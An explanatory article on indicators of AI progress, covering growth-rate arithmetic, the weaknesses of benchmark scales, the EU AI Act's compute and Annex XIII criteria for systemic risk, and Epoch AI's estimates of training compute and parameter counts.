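# Indicators of AI progress: scale, modalities, tool use, alignment effort and deployment

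## What an indicator of AI progress is

An indicator of AI progress is a quantity that people measure repeatedly and forecasters use as evidence about something harder to observe, such as how capable AI systems are, when they will be able to do some kind of work, or how dangerous they could become. People can't measure these directly, but they can count the chips in a data centre, mark a model's answers to exam questions or look up a company's revenue, and draw inferences from the results.

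The practice has one famous early success. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues treat this as an exception in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). They write that most forecasts of AI have done badly, perhaps because the usual target was "machine intelligence" in general, which, unlike chess skill, has no agreed measure.

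### Terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its parameters are the numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve its outputs. A token is the unit of text, or of encoded image or sound, that a model reads and writes. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process a given token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, sound or video.

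A language model by itself only produces tokens. To act, it needs tools, which are external functions it can call, for example to search the web, run code or send a message. An agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal by calling tools, with limited human involvement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the share of tasks solved.

### Four kinds of indicator

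Some indicators measure inputs, such as compute, money, data, staff and the effort developers spend on making systems behave as intended. Others describe properties of the finished system that don't depend on how well it performs, such as its parameter count, its modalities and the tools it can use. Performance indicators measure how well the system does on tasks. Indicators of use measure how many people and firms adopt it and what they pay.

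Indicators of AI progress follow a roughly causal order. Developers buy chips, use them to train a model and test it, and customers then decide whether it is worth having. Inputs therefore tend to be leading indicators, which move before what a forecaster wants to predict, and figures on use tend to be lagging indicators, which move after it. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what is being forecast. Revenue lags behind capability but may well lead any effect on employment, and it also pays for the next round of chips.

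Leading indicators give earlier warning but weaker evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, rates trends in compute and capital investment as highly robust signals and specific predictions of dates as poor ones. The ratings are based on how consistent and independent a signal is. The report adds that compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient. A larger training run can therefore improve capability less than expected.

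### Growth rates and doubling times

Many of these quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each year, and writers quote the growth sometimes as that factor and sometimes as a doubling time. Converting between the two is simple. A quantity that grows by a factor g per year stands at g^t times its starting value after t years. It has doubled when g^t = 2, that is, after ln 2 / ln g years. In months:

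doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 16× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 27× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 125× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× |

Going from fivefold to tenfold growth a year shortens the doubling time by only about a month and a half, but after three years it makes an eightfold difference. Small disagreements about a growth rate therefore matter a good deal when extrapolating. The formula also assumes that growth is steady, and it only works for quantities where "twice as much" means something, which excludes some of the best-known indicators.

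### What makes an indicator good

An indicator of AI progress should track what people care about. In 1984 a publisher released a book of stories and aphorisms by a program called Racter. A forecaster who had chosen "an AI publishes a book" as a milestone would have counted it as met decades too early, because the book was published for the novelty of its author. Exam results can mislead in the same way, to a lesser degree. An employer can infer something about a human candidate from a good mark in law because people who do well on the exam tend to have other abilities it doesn't test, but this may not be true of models.

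An indicator should also be comparable over time and between developers. Suppose someone measures the share of open bug reports in public software that AI can fix. As AI improves, people use it to clear the easy ones, the remaining reports get harder, and the score may fall even though the ability has risen. Benchmarks have a similar problem when harder tests replace them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the old test's human baseline is then of little use. Scores from different developers are often hard to compare because testing methods differ. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which outside evaluators obtained substantially lower scores than developers had reported, frequently with non-standard prompting.

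Some indicators are hard for outsiders to observe. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI is speeding up AI research to be the indicator most relevant to rapid gains. The companies doing that research are best placed to see this, but they have competitive reasons to keep it to themselves.

Last, an indicator should remain useful after it becomes a target. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, as has happened with many benchmarks. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023. Leading models then clustered in the high 80s, where differences in score meant little, and researchers found signs that GPT-4's training data had included some of the questions. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style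 in a public ranking of chatbots, but released a substantially different version.

A measure can stay informative even when people target it. The semiconductor industry used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady rate, as the baseline for its planning, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. The transistor count stayed informative because the industry wanted denser chips. By contrast, when a company trains a model towards a benchmark, the score rises, but the model may not gain the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

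### The trouble with the y-axis

Judging whether progress is speeding up requires comparing the sizes of gaps between measurements, so the answer depends on the kind of scale used. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. An ordinal scale gives only order, so a leaderboard shows which model is better but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Parameter counts, training time and energy are on ratio scales, and only quantities on such scales have a doubling time.

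Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no known measure on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement. A benchmark score is a valid ratio scale for the number of questions answered, but as a scale of ability it may stretch some regions and compress others, depending on which questions the designers happened to include. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is not halfway to automating mathematics. If its successor gains 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems, which could reflect a broad advance or one new skill that applies to 60 similar problems.

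Combining many benchmarks does not remove the difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each AI model, using a statistical model set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistical model assumes that benchmark scores rise roughly linearly with capability between a floor and a ceiling, and the spacing of the index depends on that assumption. Lewis points out that two different curves fit the benchmark data almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868), so the data give little reason to prefer either. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites critics of such scales in human testing who make the stronger claim that any transformation that keeps the order of the scores yields an equally valid model.

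A measure in natural units has a different problem. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. It has a true zero, and its ratios are meaningful. But Lewis observes that anything that doubles every six months gains more in its latest seven months than in all the time before. If a time horizon growing at that rate were read as capability itself, the last seven months of new releases would count as a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers up to that point.

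Epoch AI says its scale is linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but grants that other things people care about may not increase linearly with the score. This explains the index's aim without showing that the index achieves it. A better reply is to build a scale whose unit comes from theory. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) does this for one kind of problem.

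In his test a model sees the beginning of a sequence and must supply the next five terms. "H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F", for instance, lists the first letters of the chemical elements. To find how hard an item is, an automated search looks for the cheapest hint that lets a small reference model continue the sequence correctly. The difficulty, in bits, is

Kt = min over hints p of [ c(p | x) + log₂ τ ]

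Here x is the visible part of the sequence. The term c(p | x) measures how improbable the hint is, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reference model assigns to it given x. The last term, τ, is the number of tokens the reference model uses to reach the answer. Each additional bit doubles the search effort. Because the procedure starts from the rule and derives the sequence, it can certify items that no existing model solves.

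Of 151 items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference model, including a check that no comparably simple rule would continue the sequence differently. Across twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. That is a strong result for such a small reference model, although a much cruder measure of difficulty, the improbability of the visible terms alone, reaches −0.68. For the ten models that also have an ECI score, the two measures of ability correlate at 0.76.

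The number of bits depends on the reference model. Based on midpoints of the published thresholds, the ability of GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model tested, is about 160 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference and about 240 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The second figure is well beyond the hardest item that could be certified with Qwen3-8B. Ratios between models change less. GPT-5.6-sol's ability is about 1.8 times that of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first scale and 2.0 times on the second, which is encouraging for a measure meant to be a ratio scale.

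Hernández-Orallo's unit therefore does not shift when new models arrive, which answers a good part of Lewis's complaint. But the gap between those two models on the first scale is a factor of less than two in bits and more than 10²¹ in search effort, and the theory does not establish which factor measures how much more capable one model is than the other. Skill at continuing sequences also differs from skill at the work people want done.

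A trend in an indicator is valid in the indicator's own units, such as a fivefold yearly increase in training compute. Indicators are also mostly reliable for ranking models and for judging whether a model can yet do a given task. But a claim that capability itself is growing exponentially, or levelling off, needs an assumption about how the indicator relates to capability, and nobody has yet given a convincing one.

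### Choosing what to watch

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi method to ask experts which questions to research. In this method, participants answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then respond again. Of the 32 people invited, 15 took part, and 12 of them rated the resulting research questions from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. Indicators and metrics formed one of nine clusters of questions, and the quality of performance metrics was among the highest priorities. Only twelve people gave ratings, but the results show that some experts were concerned about measurement before most of today's benchmarks existed.

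A list from early 2025 contains observations that would differ between the slowest and the fastest path to human-level AI that its author could defend. On the fast path, progress in reasoning would spread from mathematics and code to tasks without clear right answers. Agents would work for hours in open settings such as the public internet, ordinary users would follow the early adopters, spending on data centres would keep multiplying, and a fundamentally new technique would arrive about once a year. On this path, most of these signs should appear in 2025 and nearly all in 2026. The method usefully excludes anything that would look the same in both scenarios, but few of the signs include a number, so an optimist and a sceptic could score the same year differently.

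Sarma and colleagues tabulate five domains to monitor: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, investment in compute, and capabilities that bear on national security. For each domain, they list the current state, what to measure, and which dispute among forecasters the measurement would help to resolve. Evidence on economic value, for example, would help to resolve how far deployment lags behind capability. The entries on the current state go out of date quickly. The table lists leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but an earlier chapter gives one model's score as roughly 85 per cent in February 2026.

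They also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, since AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other striking thresholds without much change in policy. They recommend triggers for reassessment instead. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first, but they would have to rely on the companies' own figures for the second.

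## The indicators written into the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, a developer's legal obligations can depend on several indicators of AI progress: training compute, parameters, modalities, benchmark results, access to tools and numbers of users. Compute works much like the trip wires that Sarma and colleagues warn against, except that a developer can contest the result.

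The Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and heavier duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

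### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, includes in this total every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

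A provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The duty to notify can therefore begin before training ends. Under *Article 52*, the provider may argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties stop when the Commission informs the provider. If it disagrees, those duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

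The Commission may place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the class.

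### The criteria for designation

When the Commission designates a model in this way, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces under the title *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

| Point | Criterion | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | None |
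| (c) | Training compute in FLOP, or the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training | None |
| (d) | Input and output modalities, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each, and specific types of data such as biological sequences | None |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks done without additional training, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | None |
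| (f) | Impact on the EU's internal market through reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | None |

The first three criteria overlap heavily, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. Cost, duration and energy can stand in for compute when a developer has not disclosed it, but none is an exact substitute. The same sum of money, for example, buys more computation each year.

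Under point (d), the Commission has to consider which modalities, or kinds of data, a model handles and how strong the best models are in each, since a leading video model may have used far less compute than a leading language model. Legislators left others to work out the thresholds for each modality.

Point (e) combines test performance with autonomy and access to tools, which makes it the criterion most relevant to agents. The European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it considers designating the models that agents are built on. But the annex gives no unit for either, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same model is autonomous enough to matter.

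The annex's only numerical threshold is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission presumes that a model made available to at least that many has a high impact on the internal market. This presumption covers only one of the seven criteria and does not automatically place the model in the systemic-risk class. The threshold also counts firms with access, however little they use the model, and is hard to apply to models that anyone can download without registering.

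Reach arguably deserves a weight of its own. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A slight political slant in a chatbot hardly matters in one conversation, but it could shift public opinion when millions of people use the same chatbot, even if the model isn't at the frontier. The researchers concede that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but argue that its harms are almost certainly occurring already. They propose that providers above certain thresholds report monthly user counts.

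It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a model mainly for its reach. Röttger and colleagues consider this legally feasible, and Recital 111 supports them, since it treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider of a popular but mediocre model could reasonably argue that the model falls outside that definition.

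### Which models count as general-purpose

All of this applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of those contains no number. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

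The Commission considered listing the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do, but judged this infeasible because the models and their uses vary so much. It chose compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and data in one number. The threshold of 10²³ FLOP follows from another recital, which describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. By the common rule of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that its reference models below 10²³ FLOP were academic or non-profit research projects, unlike the commercial models it wanted to cover.

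Output modality is meant to exclude large but narrow models. According to the Commission, a model that produces language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other modality gives such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators are narrower, but flexible enough to include.

The guidelines' examples show how rough this criterion is. Eight of them are specialised models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Two, a game-playing model and a weather model, fail the criterion because of their modality. The other six transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair images, compose songs or make sound effects. The Commission treats all six as meeting the criterion, then excludes them if they can do only their narrow task. It also allows exceptions for models that fall short of the criterion but are general. The criterion therefore mainly determines who has to argue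 for an exception. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of data that could count towards designation, but a model that reads and writes only DNA would normally not qualify as general-purpose under the guidelines, because it produces neither language nor pictures. The systemic-risk rules would then not apply to it at any level of compute.

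### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and the Council adopted a broad revision of the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on 8 July 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category, but did not change the 10²⁵ threshold, the notification procedure, the duties of model providers or Annex XIII. The changes for general-purpose models concern supervision. The Commission can no longer approve codes of practice through a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether they are adequate. Its AI Office also gained wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own models.

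The revision also restated the Commission's power to update the threshold and the annex without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers who neglect them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

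### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP that had been released or announced by about mid-2025. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. The number is higher now because developers have released many large models since then.

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. Where developers had published too little, it often inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. That is a large error for models near the threshold, and six of the 33 lie within 20 per cent of it. One of them is Inflection-2.5. Its developer said it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which works out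 at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI placed it at 10²⁵ because it outperformed a predecessor trained with that amount. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for outside observers than for the companies that have to notify, because providers know their own figures much better.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models (those that are highly cited, widely used, state of the art or otherwise significant) will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model above that level in its data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

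| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

To produce these numbers, Epoch AI used investment, chip prices and training time to project the compute of each year's largest training run. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be spread below that maximum roughly as it had been since 2010, and drew samples from that distribution. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP roughly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030. The range is wide mostly because of uncertainty about investment and how many companies will train models near the frontier. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later variants as one model, so a regulator who counted variants separately would get a higher total.

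California's legislators set their threshold at this higher level. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue condition, which the EU's presumption lacks, limits the number of companies affected even as the number of models rises.

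### What the threshold catches and misses

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the flagship models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had released by mid-2025. But it also continues to cover models after they stop being advanced. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, a fixed threshold falls another factor of ten behind the frontier every 18 months. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still trigger the presumption, although its capabilities might be far from those of the most advanced models. Its provider could argue this to the Commission, but the Commission would have to consider many such arguments as the number of models grows. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will need to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

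Raising the compute threshold would worsen another problem, which is that models below it become more capable every year as better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. The threshold is thus becoming too low to identify only frontier models and too high to cover every model as capable as those that worried legislators in 2024. No single number can do both, so the Commission would have to decide which purpose matters more.

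The Act's indicators don't include the compute used to run a model after training. A reasoning model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps can produce better answers without additional training. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small reasoning models from OpenAI, were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could bring such models under the Act's systemic-risk rules only by designating them or by showing through tests that they have high-impact capabilities.

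The recital doesn't name reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. But it is plainly an activity meant to improve a model before deployment, so a provider should include it in the total. Reinforcement learning does make the total harder for outsiders to estimate, because a developer may publish the size of a model and its training data without disclosing how much computation that stage used.

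The largest gap in the rules as written is their treatment of models modified by other companies. Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1-405B, whose parameters Meta released for anyone to download, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, so another company could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify it and still not count as a provider. Much smaller changes can also matter. Lawyers writing on the blog Technology's Legal Edge report seeing institutions quickly and materially change the capabilities of open models with fairly small data sets.

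The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but a developer can calculate it from the plans for a training run, before there is a model to benchmark. This is useful because, as legislators observed in Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after it is on the market, which is late to begin assessing its risks. Developers also can't easily manipulate the number, since cutting training compute to stay below the threshold usually means giving up some capability. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but they don't justify treating it as a measure of danger. The provisions for rebuttal and designation suggest that legislators understood this.

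### Alignment effort among the duties

None of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concerns the effort a developer puts into making a model behave as intended. Two models with the same compute, test results and users would be treated the same under the annex even if one developer had spent a year on alignment and the other a week. Article 52 lets a provider argue from a model's "specific characteristics" but does not specify whether these include safeguards.

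Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model among these risks, so the duties extend to alignment. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from them.

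This order makes sense for a regulator, because a developer shouldn't be able to avoid scrutiny by claiming to have been careful. It is less helpful to forecasters. The duties require companies to record testing and incidents, and those records would be useful for an indicator of alignment effort, but the incident reports go to the authorities. The public is entitled to a list of the models in the class, which won't show how much work went into making them safe.

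## Training compute and parameter counts

Most leading AI companies no longer publish how much compute they use to train their models. The main public record is Epoch AI's database of AI models, which has entries going back to 1950. Where a developer hasn't disclosed a model's compute, parameters or training data, Epoch AI tries to estimate them. The projections of how many models will cross the legal thresholds use this database, as do several of the growth rates below.

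### What the database contains

Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies for the database if it is reliably documented, learns from data, and was actually trained. The database therefore includes SNARC, one of the first neural learning machines, but not Marvin Minsky's dissertation on the theory of such machines, which reports no trained model. On 13 June 2026 the database held 3,545 models.

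Epoch AI labels a subset of models "notable". A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results or historical significance. It also qualifies if training it cost more than $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add others at their discretion. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute.

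These rules affect the trends because the cost criterion selects models partly by training compute, the quantity whose growth is being measured, and its threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. The trend in notable models therefore describes the upper end of the field and may rise faster than compute for AI models in general. Frontier models, which Epoch AI's *Overview* defines as those in the top ten by training compute when released, are meant to represent the upper end, so it is clear what their trend describes.

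Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and worse for specialised fields such as audio. Prominent models usually enter the database within days, but others can take months, so the most recent part of any chart is incomplete.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The method that Epoch AI's *Estimation* prefers is to count the operations. When a model processes a token, it uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

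C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, all active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6ND is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule is an approximation and is less accurate for small models. The original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design nearly all language models are based on, had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training. The rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in look-up tables, which need almost no arithmetic. Such tables hold a small fraction of the parameters in a large modern model.

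The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30 per cent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Developers rarely report utilisation, so anyone using this method usually has to guess it.

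Epoch AI infers some models' training compute from their benchmark scores when the other two methods are not possible. Studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute have to exclude these estimates, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

Each record has a confidence grade, which corresponds to a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. GPT-4's estimate is graded "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on what hardware. The interval around its 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP runs from 7 × 10²³, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, to 6 × 10²⁶, more than the largest run now known. Growth rates are more reliable than individual figures because errors in different records partly cancel, but they would not cancel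 if estimates drifted in one direction as companies disclosed less.

Epoch AI also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips carry out 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches to 8-bit can roughly double the count without buying hardware. Some of the measured growth may come from this switch.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. Over three years, that interval compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold growth. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times the central estimate for GPT-4, though there may well be larger ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes, in a footnote to the growth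 figure, that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore well established up to GPT-4 and its first successors, but more of an extrapolation for 2026.

Other measures of computing power have grown more slowly. The table converts each growth rate to a doubling time, or the reverse.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
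| Compute of frontier language-model training runs | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 2023–2025 | about 4× | 6 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | about 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Length of frontier training runs | since 2020 | 1.4× | 25 months |

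The nine-month figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, describes the new capacity that chip makers sell each quarter, not the total installed. Sales grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold a year, when Nvidia's H100 chip met the first rush of demand after ChatGPT. There are some signs of a further slowdown since, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s sold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at about that rate too.

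Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If the compute used in a training run grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run's share of new computing power must double each year. Longer runs account for part of the difference. If their duration grows 1.4-fold a year, the computing power in use at once needs to grow only about 3.6-fold. But Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, presumably because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would need to find more chips to keep up the same pace.

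Leading AI developers can still increase their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which was only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its annual capital spending every year, which was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026. A slowdown around the end of the decade therefore seems likely unless AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

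### Why parameter counts stopped being a simple measure

For several years, parameter count was the obvious way to compare language models. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion, but OpenAI never confirmed that number. Since then, the leading American companies have mostly not disclosed the sizes of their flagship models.

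Sparse models have two parameter counts: the total, and the active parameters used for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the usual kind, a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The active parameters determine how much computation each token takes, so their number is the N in the formula for training compute. But all the parameters take up memory and can store what the model has learned. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about a thirtieth of them for each token. It has many more total parameters than Llama 3.3 70B, but about half as many active ones.

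The third complication was that flagship models got smaller. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, based these estimates on prices and speeds. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4, assuming each chip cost $3 an hour. With a profit margin included, a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size best matched GPT-4o's speed and price. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

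Training compute kept growing in the meantime, which was possible because it depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. A larger model costs more every time someone uses it, whereas extra training data adds a cost only once, so training smaller models for longer made sense when demand jumped after ChatGPT. Research had also shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Developers learned to train small models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. Reasoning models, which may write ten tokens of working for each token the user sees, made cheap and fast generation more valuable.

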